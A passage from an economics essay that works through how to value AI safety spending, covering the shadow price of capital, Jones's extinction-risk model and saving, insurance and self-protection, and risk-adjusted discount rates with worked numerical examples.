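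The formula also assumes that the government spends the tax revenue in the wedge on things people value at a dollar per dollar spent. Li and Pizer mention that public projects may be worth more than they cost, and estimate that this would raise their preferred SPC from 1.5 to 1.7. At a 40% return, each dollar of displaced capital reduces tax revenue by 14 cents a year, so the quality of public spending would matter much more than it does now.

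### Capital that safety work preserves

Analysts have traditionally applied the SPC only to costs. Newell and colleagues object that benefits can preserve capital. Slowing climate change, for example, protects coastal roads and buildings. It also prevents deaths, and people who survive go on working and saving. Without better information, Newell and colleagues assume that 22% of both costs and benefits fall on capital, in line with the American saving rate. They also test two extremes, in which all costs displace capital and no benefits preserve it, or the reverse.

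AI safety work could preserve a great deal of capital. Suppose an AI-run attack in year ten would destroy $2 billion of power equipment and cause another $3 billion of lost consumption. If the boom has just ended and the SPC is 1.12, preventing the attack is worth $5.24 billion in that year's consumption. If a second decade of boom is about to begin and the SPC is 2.2, it is worth $7.4 billion. The analyst must use the SPC for the year of the attack, which can be quite different from the one she applies to today's cost.

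The shadow price of capital (SPC) cancels out when it stays constant and costs and benefits fall on capital in equal proportions. If a project displaces $1 billion of data centres now and saves $5 billion of data centres later, whether it passes depends on the discount rate r_c, not on the SPC. Displaced capital is therefore a weaker argument against safety spending that protects capital than against safety spending that protects consumption.

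Extinction needs separate treatment. It would leave nobody to use the machines, and the value of survival already includes everything people would have consumed with their help. Adding the value of the machines would count the same loss twice.

### What a consumption tax displaces

Applying the shadow price of capital (SPC) requires knowing what a project displaces. EPA considers this the hardest part of the method because there is little evidence on it. What AI safety spending displaces depends largely on how people pay for it.

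A tax on consumption mostly displaces consumption, although some households keep up their spending by saving less. In the earlier example of a $1 billion tax, saving fell by $200 million and consumption by $800 million. The SPC applies only to the $200 million, so at an SPC of 2.2 the total cost is $1.24 billion.

Government borrowing can displace much more investment than taxes do, because the state competes with companies for savings. EPA's example is a project financed with 75% debt and 25% taxes, where the debt displaces an equal amount of investment and the taxes displace consumption. At a shadow price of capital (SPC) of 1.17, each dollar spent costs society $1.13. During a ten-year AI boom, with an SPC of 2.2, each dollar would cost $1.90.

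EPA adds that foreign lenders may supply the money instead, in which case American investment hardly falls. It thinks most environmental rules are too small to displace much capital in an economy as open as the American one. AI safety programmes of a few billion dollars are probably too small as well. But foreign savings also have other uses, and a catastrophe would harm people in other countries too. Someone who counts benefits to the whole world should also count the investment displaced abroad.

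The table shows how much one dollar of safety spending costs society at today's SPC, at the SPC in a ten-year boom, and at the SPC in an endless boom. The last two rows are about computing power.

| What pays for a dollar of safety work | SPC 1.12 | SPC 2.2 | SPC 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on consumption, one fifth of it from saving | $1.02 | $1.24 | $3.80 |
| Three quarters debt, one quarter taxes | $1.09 | $1.90 | $11.50 |
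| Chips that would have served households | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Chips that would have trained a model | $1.12 | $2.20 | $15.00 |

### What safety work on existing chips displaces

When a company moves chips to safety experiments, the chips still exist afterwards, but society loses whatever they would have produced in the meantime. If they would have been used to answer households' questions or make films, the loss is consumption and needs no adjustment. If they would have been used to train a new model, the loss is capital, because a model remains useful for some time after training.

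One percent of this year's computing commitment at a company like OpenAI was about $500 million. If those chips would otherwise have trained models, the cost to society is $560 million at today's shadow price of capital and $1.1 billion at the start of a ten-year boom. If they would otherwise have served households, the cost is $500 million in both cases.

The higher figures are probably too high for AI models, which age quickly. If a model loses 70% of its value in a year, instead of the 10% assumed so far, the SPC in the boom with little reinvestment falls from 1.56 to 1.2, because a model that was never built would soon have been out of date. Heavy reinvestment weakens this effect, as companies would use the earnings from each model to build the next one.

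A company that rents extra chips for safety work may still displace other AI work. If chip factories are at full capacity, its demand raises the rent and some other user goes without. That user might be a film studio or a rival laboratory, and the safety team usually won't know which. Once factories can expand, extra demand leads to more chips, and the cost depends on where the money came from, as with any other purchase.

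### What a delay in training displaces

A delay postpones the use of capital without removing it. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose it had $10 billion of equipment ready for the training run. Multiplying $10 billion by an SPC of 2.2 gives $22 billion, which would be the cost of destroying the equipment. That overstates the cost of the delay, because the equipment is still there when the delay ends.

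The loss is six weeks of the equipment's output. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, a dollar of AI capital must produce about 40 cents a year to be worth buying, so $10 billion of it produces about $460 million in six weeks. The 40 cents include 25 cents to replace worn-out servers, which count toward the cost because chips become outdated even when unused. If the lost output is all capital, an SPC of 2.2 makes it worth about $1 billion of consumption.

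This is the loss if the chips sit idle. If Anthropic uses them to serve customers in the meantime, society loses only the difference between what the training run would have been worth and what those customers get. The loss is smaller still if people who would have bought the new model can use a rival's for six weeks, because they are worse off only to the extent that the rival's model is worse.

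A delay by all leading developers would be different, because customers would have no equally advanced model to turn to. If the entire boom then started six weeks later, an economy growing by 25% a year would be about 2.5% smaller at every later date until the boom ended. These losses already include the effects of machines not built during the delay, so the analyst can discount the lost consumption directly and must not also apply the SPC. With an η of 1, discounting at 26% almost exactly offsets the 25% growth, so each year of the boom adds about 2.5% of current annual consumption to the cost, or roughly 25% over ten years.

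## Safety spending as a substitute for saving

The shadow price of capital measures what a dollar of safety spending costs society. The amount worth spending depends on how much it lowers the risk and how much people value survival. Jones has the best-known estimate of this amount for extinction risk.

### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability m(x). Otherwise it goes on to enjoy a future well-being of V. People choose x to make

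u(c) + (1 − m(x)) × β × V

as large as possible, where u(c) is the well-being they get from consumption and β discounts V by one period. They should add to safety spending until

u′(c) = −m′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the well-being they lose by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the cut in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the well-being at stake.

Most of Jones's inputs are conventional. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. He sets η at 2, discounts by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. His inputs about safety spending are guesses. In the baseline case, extinction risk is 1% without safety spending, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove a quarter of the risk.

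Jones finds that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and it was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

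These percentages are too high for the risks Jones assumes, because his March 2025 calculation counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs $134,000 per person. The resulting fall of 0.33 percentage points in each person's risk of death is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The last column below shows the solution to Jones's equation with all ten years of cost included.

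| Case | Jones's result | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0% |
| A life is worth $15 million instead of $10 million | 20.2% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.6% |

With the full cost included, the best share to spend on safety is 15.8% if the initial risk is 10%, because ten times the risk offsets ten times the cost. At a risk of 5%, the best share is 8.3%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk, including permanent loss of control, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Very large safety spending can therefore be justified on selfish grounds, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline.

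### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, restates Jones's condition in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). Under this condition, if a life is worth $10 million, the last dollar spent per person must cut each person's risk of death by one in ten million.

He then questions whether spending would be that effective. In a rough calculation early in the paper, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. On that assumption, Lashkari's version of the condition justifies spending about $1,000 per person. The baseline calculation gives nearly $14,000, mainly because the assumed reduction is 0.275%, and neither percentage comes from data.

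Lashkari also doubts that safety spending is a separate choice from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast or in what way companies build AI. He therefore sketches a model in which society chooses both at once, year by year, as it learns more about the danger. Another suggestion is to choose the policy with the best worst case, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Under this rule, society should spend a great deal if the worst case is a high risk that safety work can reduce, but nothing if safety work can't reduce it, since spending would only make that case worse.

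He still has doubts about the comparison with Covid-19, because people could see the deaths and knew what they gave up by staying home. Climate change may be a better comparison, and he estimates that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

### Adding saving to the model

Income in Jones's model is set outside the model and nobody can invest it, so the model can't show whether safety spending should compete with investment. Neither Jones nor Lashkari adds saving, so the following extension is an illustration and not a published result.

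Suppose people can also save an amount k, so that c + x + k = y. If humanity survives, their savings become (1 + r) × k in the next period, when they consume c′. They now have two conditions to meet:

Safety: u′(c) = −m′(x) × β × V

Saving: u′(c) = (1 − m) × β × (1 + r) × u′(c′)

In the saving condition, a dollar given up today brings back 1 + r dollars, but only if there is anyone left to spend them. Both right-hand sides equal u′(c), so they must equal each other. Cancelling β and dividing by u′(c′) gives

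−m′(x) × V / u′(c′) = (1 − m) × (1 + r).

The value of survival in next period's dollars is V / u′(c′), so the left side is what the last dollar of safety spending earns, and the right side is what the last dollar of capital earns after allowing for extinction. If capital earns 30% and the extinction risk is 1%, the last dollar of each must return about $1.29, so people who insist that safety spending should match the return on capital are right about this.

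The safety condition on its own leads to a different-looking test. Dividing it by u′(c) gives

−m′(x) × βV / u′(c) = 1,

where βV / u′(c) is the value of survival in today's dollars. The return on capital doesn't appear at all.

### A programme that costs $280 per person

An example shows why both tests give the same answer. Suppose survival is worth 180 years of consumption, or $10 million per person, and a safety programme costs 0.5% of one year's consumption, or $280 per person. That is about $95 billion for the United States. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.0028 percentage points, or about 1 in 36,000.

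Now suppose capital earns 30% a year for ten years. The $280 would grow 13.8 times, to about $3,860. But people who have saved as much as they want regard $1 today and $13.80 in year ten as equally good, leaving aside the small chance of extinction. If survival is worth $10 million to them in today's dollars, it is worth $138 million in year-ten dollars. Dividing $3,860 by $138 million again gives 0.0028 percentage points.

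An analyst who multiplied the cost by 13.8 but left the value of survival at $10 million would require a cut of 0.039 percentage points, and so would reject programmes worth almost fourteen times their cost.

Obstacles to saving raise the risk reduction that a programme must achieve. With a shadow price of capital of 2, a programme that displaces only capital must lower the risk by 0.0056 percentage points, twice as much as before. Even a shadow price of 15, the value from the endless boom, raises the requirement only to 0.042 points.

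The return on capital can also matter indirectly, by changing how much people consume today. At 30%, they may want to save much more. If they halve their consumption and η is 2, an extra dollar of consumption today is worth four times as much to them. Provided V stays about the same, survival is then worth $2.5 million in today's dollars instead of $10 million, so the $280 programme must cut the risk by 0.011 percentage points to be worthwhile.

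### Rivals for the same budget

Safety and saving make each other more valuable. Savings are useless after extinction, so lowering that risk makes saving more attractive. If safety work raised the chance of survival from 50% to 75%, the expected payoff from saving would rise by half. People with more savings also have a better future to lose, so they have more reason to protect it.

Saving and safety spending also compete for the same income, and for an ordinary household this effect is far stronger. An extra dollar of savings adds about one dollar to the $10 million value of surviving, so it makes safety work more valuable by one part in ten million. But it also takes a dollar out of this year's $56,000 of consumption. With an η of 2, that makes each remaining dollar more valuable by one part in 28,000, an effect over 350 times as large. A household that decides to save more should therefore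 cut back a little on safety. Only money from outside, such as an inheritance, gives it reason to increase both.

### Prevention when money can repair the loss

Economists have mostly studied saving and prevention for losses such as a burglary. *On the substitution between saving and prevention* (Menegatti and Rebessi, 2010) considers a person who may lose a fixed sum next year. She can save, or she can pay now for something that makes the loss less likely, such as a burglar alarm. The two compete for her budget. Saving also makes the alarm less valuable to her, because losing $1,000 hurts less if she has $50,000 in the bank. If a higher interest rate leads her to save more, she spends less on prevention.

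Their condition is simplest when she can buy insurance at a fair price:

−p′(e) × l = 1 + r,

where l is the loss and p(e) is its probability when she spends e on prevention. This looks much like the condition for extinction, but here the return on capital doesn't cancel, because the loss is a fixed amount of money. Take an insured loss of $5 billion in year ten. If capital earns 3% a year, a million dollars spent on prevention today must lower the probability by 0.027 percentage points. At 30%, it must lower it by 0.28 points. High returns on AI capital therefore do set a higher bar for preventing repairable harms such as fraud or damaged equipment.

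Hofmann and Peter (2012) show in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Increased Risk Aversion* that savings also compete with measures that make a loss smaller. In a later paper, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, they find that when people can choose how much to save, more risk-averse people always spend more on making the loss smaller, but spend more on making it less likely only if its probability is low enough.

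The relationship is less clear for losses of health. Liu and Menegatti (2019), in *Optimal saving and health prevention*, find that saving and prevention can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending partly on how a person values money when she is ill. If she would need the money for care, savings make illness less harmful and so give her less reason to prevent it. If she could no longer enjoy spending the money, saving gives her more reason to stay healthy. Extinction is an extreme version of the second case, since nobody would be left to spend the savings.

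AI catastrophes short of extinction differ in how much savings would help the people affected. Lashkari's examples include mass unemployment and a concentration of political power. Savings would help a worker who lost her job to AI, so for her they partly substitute for preventing that outcome. They would help much less against a regime that could confiscate them.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

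The $280 example kept the value of survival fixed, but explosive growth would change the life people stand to lose. Suppose a year of life is now worth five years of consumption, which is close to a recent American estimate, and consumption then rises 13.8-fold. The illustration below uses Jones's form of the utility function.

| η | Value of a later life-year, in years of today's consumption | Same life-year, in years of consumption at that time |
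|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 82 |

With Jones's η of 2, growth makes a future life-year only about 18% more valuable in today's terms, because people already have most of the benefit that money can bring. The programme must therefore cut risk by almost as much as it would without growth. Since extra consumption adds so little to their lives once they are rich, people would then give up a very large amount of it to live longer.

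In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build a theory of extinction risk on this effect and call safety a luxury. In their model, technology raises both the consumption people can afford and the yearly risk of extinction. A planner can lower the risk by giving up some consumption. At first, people are poor and the future is worth less, so the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Later, the planner gives up a growing share. If η is above 1, the risk then falls quickly enough that humanity may survive indefinitely. If η is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or levels off, and extinction is certain in the end.

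In their example, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the extinction risk is now about 0.1% a year. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period. Consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because safety takes up a growing share of what the economy can produce.

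Applying the same formula to technology that grows by 30% a year gives long-run consumption growth of 12%. With the paper's pure time preference of 2%, the Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 20%, compared with 47% if consumption also grew by 30%. Safety spending that slowed consumption growth this much would therefore cut the discount rate by more than half.

The theory depends on a planner who responds well to the danger. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster growth can raise the risk if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may be high. But technology in their 2024 model grows at a rate nobody chooses, so, like Jones, they compare safety with consumption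 rather than investment.

### Taking chips from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to modelling a choice between safety and investment. In its model, a single AI company divides its chips among safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which makes its AI models more powerful. Serving customers is like consumption, and capability research is like investment because it gives customers better AI models later and frees chips to serve them once it is finished.

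Gan asks whether chips for safety work should come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers reduces services now, while taking them from research delays the benefits of the finished models. Taking them from research sacrifices less if finishing the models would increase customers' services by less than 34%. If the increase would be larger, safety should take chips only from customers. A high return on capability research therefore affects where the chips for safety should come from, but safety work can still be worth funding.

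In the main scenario, taking chips from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the most dangerous period. The 75% is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than Gan's own estimate. The better source of chips also depends on how the company uses them now. One leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that when so much computing goes to research, cutting some of it causes little delay. Taking chips from capability research therefore sacrifices less than taking them from customers, even if finishing that research would free a great many chips for customers.

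### If spending hardly lowers the risk

All these results assume that safety spending works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. It considers a government that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% and delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no division of chips can achieve both.

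The $280 programme has the same problem. With Jones's baseline inputs, it would lower extinction risk by only 0.0017 percentage points, less than the 0.0028 needed to justify its cost. If the initial risk were 10%, it would lower the risk by 0.017 points and be worth about six times its cost. But if safety work were also a tenth as effective, the programme would again not be worth its cost. The return on capital does not affect any of these results.

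When even the first dollar of safety spending fails the test, people should spend nothing on safety and divide their income between consumption and saving.

Dangers that come later can weaken the case for safety work today. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds the risk of extinction to a model in which people discount the future only because they may die. The higher that risk, the less the future is worth and the less reason people have to protect it. Suppose a person has forty years left to live and discounts the future by 1% a year. If humanity survives the present danger but then faces a 5% risk of extinction every year, the expected value of her remaining life falls by about 54%. To be worthwhile, the $280 programme must then lower today's risk by 0.0061 points instead of 0.0028.

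### If future generations count

When Jones counts one future generation the same size as the present one, he values each life in it twice as much as the remaining life of a middle-aged American today. Including that generation triples the value of survival, so the $280 programme needs to lower the risk by only 0.0009 percentage points.

But a planner who cares more about the future should also want more investment. Suppose the planner gives three times as much weight as savers do to everything that happens after today. If the programme takes money from consumption, the required cut falls to a third. If it takes money from capital, the planner must also give triple weight to the future output of the lost machines, so the required cut stays at 0.0028 points. Jones's case is probably closer to the lower figure, because most machines built today will have worn out before a new generation can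 use them, whereas extinction would prevent that generation from existing.

Patience also makes later dangers more important. A planner who uses Stern's ρ of 0.1% and counts all future generations places enormous value on them if humanity becomes safe after the present danger. If a 5% risk of extinction remains every year, that value falls by about 98%.

Governments may not need to count future generations to justify more safety work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They argue that this risk justifies spending much more than governments do now.

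Shulman and Thornley also warn that counting every possible future person would justify larger sacrifices than they think voters in a democracy would accept. If a thousand future generations each had the value that Jones gives to one, people alive today should pay $280 each to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 70 million. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments base policy on what people alive today would gain, and pay for measures that mainly help later generations only as far as today's voters are willing to.

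## Safety spending as insurance

Home insurance costs a household more, on average, than it pays out, but it can still be worth buying because the money arrives after a fire, when the household needs it most. If AI safety spending works the same way, it can be worthwhile even if it earns less than AI shares. However, some safety work brings most of its benefits when people are rich, and preventing extinction fits neither pattern.

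### Three ways to deal with a possible loss

Economists still use the categories that Ehrlich and Becker (1972) introduced in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Market insurance pays people who suffer a loss. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. A homeowner can buy a fire policy, install sprinklers or replace faulty wiring. Many measures do two of these at once, as Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) point out in *Risk and Choice*. Driving more slowly, for example, makes a crash less likely and less severe. In AI safety, a test that catches a dangerous model before release is self-protection, while backup power for hospitals is self-insurance against an AI-run attack on the grid.

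Fire insurance works because most houses don't burn down in any given year, so everyone's premiums can pay for the few that do. A global AI disaster would hit most policyholders at once, and probably also the companies the insurer had invested their premiums in. Governments face a similar difficulty with threats to a whole country, and *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) studies how governments can use self-insurance and self-protection instead.

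An insurance policy or compensation fund can't help against extinction because nobody would be left to receive the money. Self-insurance could help only if it kept some people alive, for example in shelters; otherwise, the only option is self-protection.

Insurance can also be useless for losses that people survive. Most parents would give almost everything they own to save their child's life, but few insure it for a large sum, because the money would not replace the child. Weak demand for insurance against a loss is therefore no evidence that people care little about preventing it. Cook and Graham extended Ehrlich and Becker's theory to irreplaceable goods.

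Where market insurance does exist, it can encourage prevention. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) cites Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that the two can be complements. If an insurer charges less for a house with safe wiring, an insured owner has a reason to fix the wiring. Liability insurance could give AI companies a similar reason to guard against fraud or equipment damage, if insurers can measure the risk. It can't do this for extinction, because an insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no reason to check how careful a company is.

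### Why cautious people may spend less on prevention

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that people who dislike risk more do not always spend more on prevention. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter 2024) explains why with an example. Someone has $200 and a 65% chance of losing $100 of it. She can pay $30 to lower that chance to 35%.

| | If the loss happens | If it doesn't | Average |
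|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | $100 (65% chance) | $200 (35% chance) | $135 |
| With protection | $70 (35% chance) | $170 (65% chance) | $135 |

Both rows have the same average and variance, but protection lowers the worst outcome from $100 to $70. Someone who fears the worst outcome most will keep the $30, including everyone whose utility function has the constant η assumed so far.

Insurance takes money from the good outcome and adds it to the bad one, while self-protection costs money in both. In *The Value of Risk Reduction*, Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt trace the ambiguous effect of risk aversion on self-protection to the fact that paying for protection makes things worse if the loss happens anyway. This matters less when a loss is unlikely. In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example, risk aversion increases self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one half. The threshold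 is lower for people who fear the worst outcome most. Peter adds that the threshold depends on the preferences of the people being compared, which makes it hard to test.

A society that spends its reserves on preventing an AI-run attack will have less money for repairs if the attack succeeds. It may therefore want to keep some money for relief, especially if it considers an attack likely. This is Dionne and Eeckhoudt's reason for limiting spending on prevention, but it doesn't apply to extinction. Money spent on a failed safety programme doesn't make extinction any worse, because no one is left to need it.

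### Climate policy: insurance or a bet on growth?

Insurance is valuable because it pays when people are poor. The same idea can be applied to any public project by adjusting its discount rate. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) use the standard rule in *The climate beta*:

discount rate = safe rate + beta × risk premium.

A project's beta is the percentage by which its benefits rise when people's total consumption is 1% higher. (In Jones's model, β instead means the weight on well-being one period later.) Over the past 150 years, the safe rate in the United States has averaged about 1.6% and the risk premium about 4.8 percentage points. A project whose benefits are unrelated to the economy has a beta of 0 and a discount rate of 1.6%. With a beta of 2 the rate is 11.2%, and with a beta of −0.5 it is −0.8%.

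Climate economists have argued for two decades about whether cutting emissions has a positive or a negative beta. Howarth (2003), in *Discounting and Uncertainty in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, objected to the common practice of discounting climate benefits at the return on shares, because most of that return is a risk premium, whereas cutting emissions reduces risk. He recommended using the return on safe assets, between 0% and 2.6%, and adjusting the benefits for the value of reducing risk.

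Weitzman (2013) took a middle position in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*. He divided a project's benefits into a part that rises and falls with the economy, which he discounted at 7%, and a part that is independent of it, which he discounted at 1%. The second part is a "tail hedge" because people can expect to receive it even in a catastrophe. A dollar of the second part received in 150 years is worth over 8,000 times as much today as a dollar of the first part received then. A project with equal parts of both therefore has a discount rate of 4% at first, but only 1.7% for benefits a century away.

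The effect on climate policy is large. American officials had estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $21, using a constant discount rate of 3%. When Weitzman assumed that a third of the benefits depend on the economy, his rate also started at 3%, but he estimated the damage at $183. Even when he assumed that five sixths of the benefits do, his estimate was $45.

Economists disagree about the beta itself, and Dietz and colleagues found that it depends on whether the uncertainty is about the climate or economic growth. If the planet warms more than expected, people are poorer and lower emissions are worth more to them, which makes the beta negative. If the economy grows faster than expected, people are richer, but they also emit more and have more to lose, so the benefits of lower emissions are largest when people are rich. In a simple model with climate damage at 5% of output,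 uncertainty about the climate gives a beta of about −19, while uncertainty about growth gives about 2.2 if damage rises with the square of warming.

Dietz and colleagues combined them by running a modified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs. Uncertainty about growth dominated. The beta was between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century, so in this model climate policy adds to the risk that future people bear. Weitzman thinks models of this kind tend to produce a high beta unless catastrophes are weighted heavily. Dietz and colleagues included extreme warming and steeply rising damage, but the only disasters in the model's economy were those caused by the climate.

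AI safety has the same two kinds of uncertainty. If the main uncertainty is how fast AI will make the economy grow, many of the benefits of safety work will come in rich futures, which have more AI systems and more property to protect. If the main uncertainty is how dangerous a given AI system is, the benefits will come in futures that an accident or attack would otherwise have made poor.

Barro (2013) studied the second kind of uncertainty in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*. Assuming disasters like those in economic history, he found that it can be right to spend a significant share of output on environmental protection, even when time preference and returns on capital are ordinary. This result depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. He could not determine the probability of a disaster or how much spending lowers it, and these are also the main unknowns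 in AI safety.

### Does the correction matter?

Moore and Vining (2018) accept that analysts should adjust a project's benefits for risk before discounting them at a safe rate, but think the adjustment is usually too small to matter. Gollier (2023) disagrees in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*. He observes that most institutions use nearly the same discount rate for safe and risky projects, and calculates that this misallocates capital and causes large welfare losses.

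There are two ways to measure the risk premium, and they can give very different results. Dietz and colleagues get a premium of about 5 percentage points from share prices, but only 0.2 points from how much consumption varies in their model. With the smaller figure, a project's beta hardly affects its discount rate.

A high beta also doesn't make a project a bad one. Benefits that grow with the economy are larger on average, and Dietz and colleagues show that this usually outweighs the higher discount rate. In their model, the present value of a project rises with its beta as long as

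beta > η − (average growth / variance of growth).

With an η of 2, average growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the right side is −10.5, and nearly every project passes. The result is less likely to hold in an AI boom. If growth averages 10% with a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier example of precautionary saving, the right side is 0.9. A project with a beta of 0.5 would then lose value if its benefits depended slightly more on the economy.

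Analysts should forecast benefits and choose the discount rate together. An analyst who assumes that an AI boom will make cyberattacks ten times as costly should also assume that the people who avoid those losses will be much richer.

### Three possible economies in ten years

In this illustrative example, people consume 1 unit today and will be in one of three situations in ten years. Pure time preference is about 1% a year, so β, the weight on well-being in ten years, is 0.9. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1 divided by consumption squared.

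| State in ten years | Probability | Consumption | Value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 60% | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| Boom | 35% | 5 | 0.04 |
| Non-fatal AI disaster | 5% | 0.5 | 4 |

An extra unit is worth 100 times as much in the disaster as in the boom. To find what an asset is worth today, multiply its payoff in each state by the probability and by the value of an extra unit, add up the results, and multiply by 0.9. A safe bond that pays 1 in every state is worth

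0.9 × (0.60 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 4) = 0.57.

Someone who buys it for 0.57 and gets 1 after ten years earns 5.8% a year. The other rows of this table come from the same calculation.

| What people buy | Payoff in ordinary growth | Payoff in boom | Payoff in disaster | Average payoff | Value today | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 5.8% |
| AI share | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 4.11 | 0.54 | 22.6% |
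| Disaster relief | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −12% |
| Cut in extinction risk | 1.44 | 25 | 0.25 | 9.63 | 0.90 | 26.7% |

The safe rate is 5.8% a year, which is low for an economy that could boom. Average consumption in year ten is 2.5 units, and if people were certain to get that much, the bond would have to return 21% a year. They accept less because they might be poor instead. The disaster has only a 5% probability but accounts for almost a third of the bond's value. If ordinary growth replaced the disaster, the safe rate would be 9.1%.

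The AI share is worth less than the bond, although it pays four times as much on average. The boom provides 85% of its average payoff but only 23% of its value, because people in a boom have little use for more money. The correction for risk is therefore large in this economy, and investors hold the share only if it returns 22.6% a year, almost 17 percentage points more than the bond.

Disaster relief is worth buying even at an average return of −12%. Suppose a government spends $1 billion today on emergency power and food stocks. The spending is worth its cost if it provides at least $5.6 billion of relief in a disaster, although the average benefit is then only $280 million because the disaster has a 5% chance of happening. An official who discounted the average benefit at 7%, the American rate for federal spending, would require $39 billion of relief in a disaster. An official who used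 the return on AI shares would require $153 billion, and so would reject programmes worth up to 27 times their cost.

### Why extinction risk shows a 26.7% return

Because the last row of the table measures survival in goods, it makes cutting extinction risk look like an even riskier investment than the AI share. Suppose people would give up 1 unit of consumption today for a small cut in risk, and the same cut would do them just as much good in every state in year ten. In the boom, an extra unit is worth only 1/25 as much as today, so they would give up 25 units for the cut. In the disaster, they would give up only a quarter of a unit.

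On average they would give up 9.63 units, a return of 26.7% a year on today's value of 0.90. In Dietz and colleagues' terms, cutting extinction risk has a beta of 2, the same as η, because the amount people would give up for it rises with the square of their consumption.

The present value does not depend on growth. If consumption in the boom were 50 instead of 5, the implied return would rise to 99% a year, but the present value would still be 0.90. It also does not depend on which state the extinction risk is in. The implied return would be 39% if all of the risk were in the boom and −12% if it were all in the disaster, but the present value of a given cut in overall risk would be 0.90 in both cases, because only pure time preference reduces that value.

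Analysts can easily misuse the 26.7% rate. Someone who values survival at today's 1 unit and discounts it at that rate gets 0.09, about a tenth of the correct value. The opposite error is to take the 9.63 units that people in year ten would pay on average and discount them at the safe rate, which gives 5.5, six times the correct value. The safest method is to value survival in well-being and then convert the result into today's consumption, as the safety condition in Jones's model does.

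Treating survival as worth the same in every state is an approximation. With Jones's utility function, if a year of life today is worth five years of today's consumption, a year of life is worth 4 in the disaster, 5.2 in ordinary growth and 5.8 in the boom. The average is 5.3, and using it raises the present value by only 7%.

### AI shares as insurance for households

The AI share in the example does badly in the disaster, as it would if an attack destroyed data centres. It would do well in a disaster in which AI takes over most jobs. If the share paid 10 in the disaster instead of 0.2, investors would accept a return of 7.2% a year rather than 22.6%.

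*Hedging the Singularity* models this kind of displacement. The paper states that it was generated by AI. Chen wrote the specification that the AI agents worked from, the preface and most of one appendix. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. With the assumed risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar becomes about three times as valuable to them. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%.

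Households therefore pay more for AI shares:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

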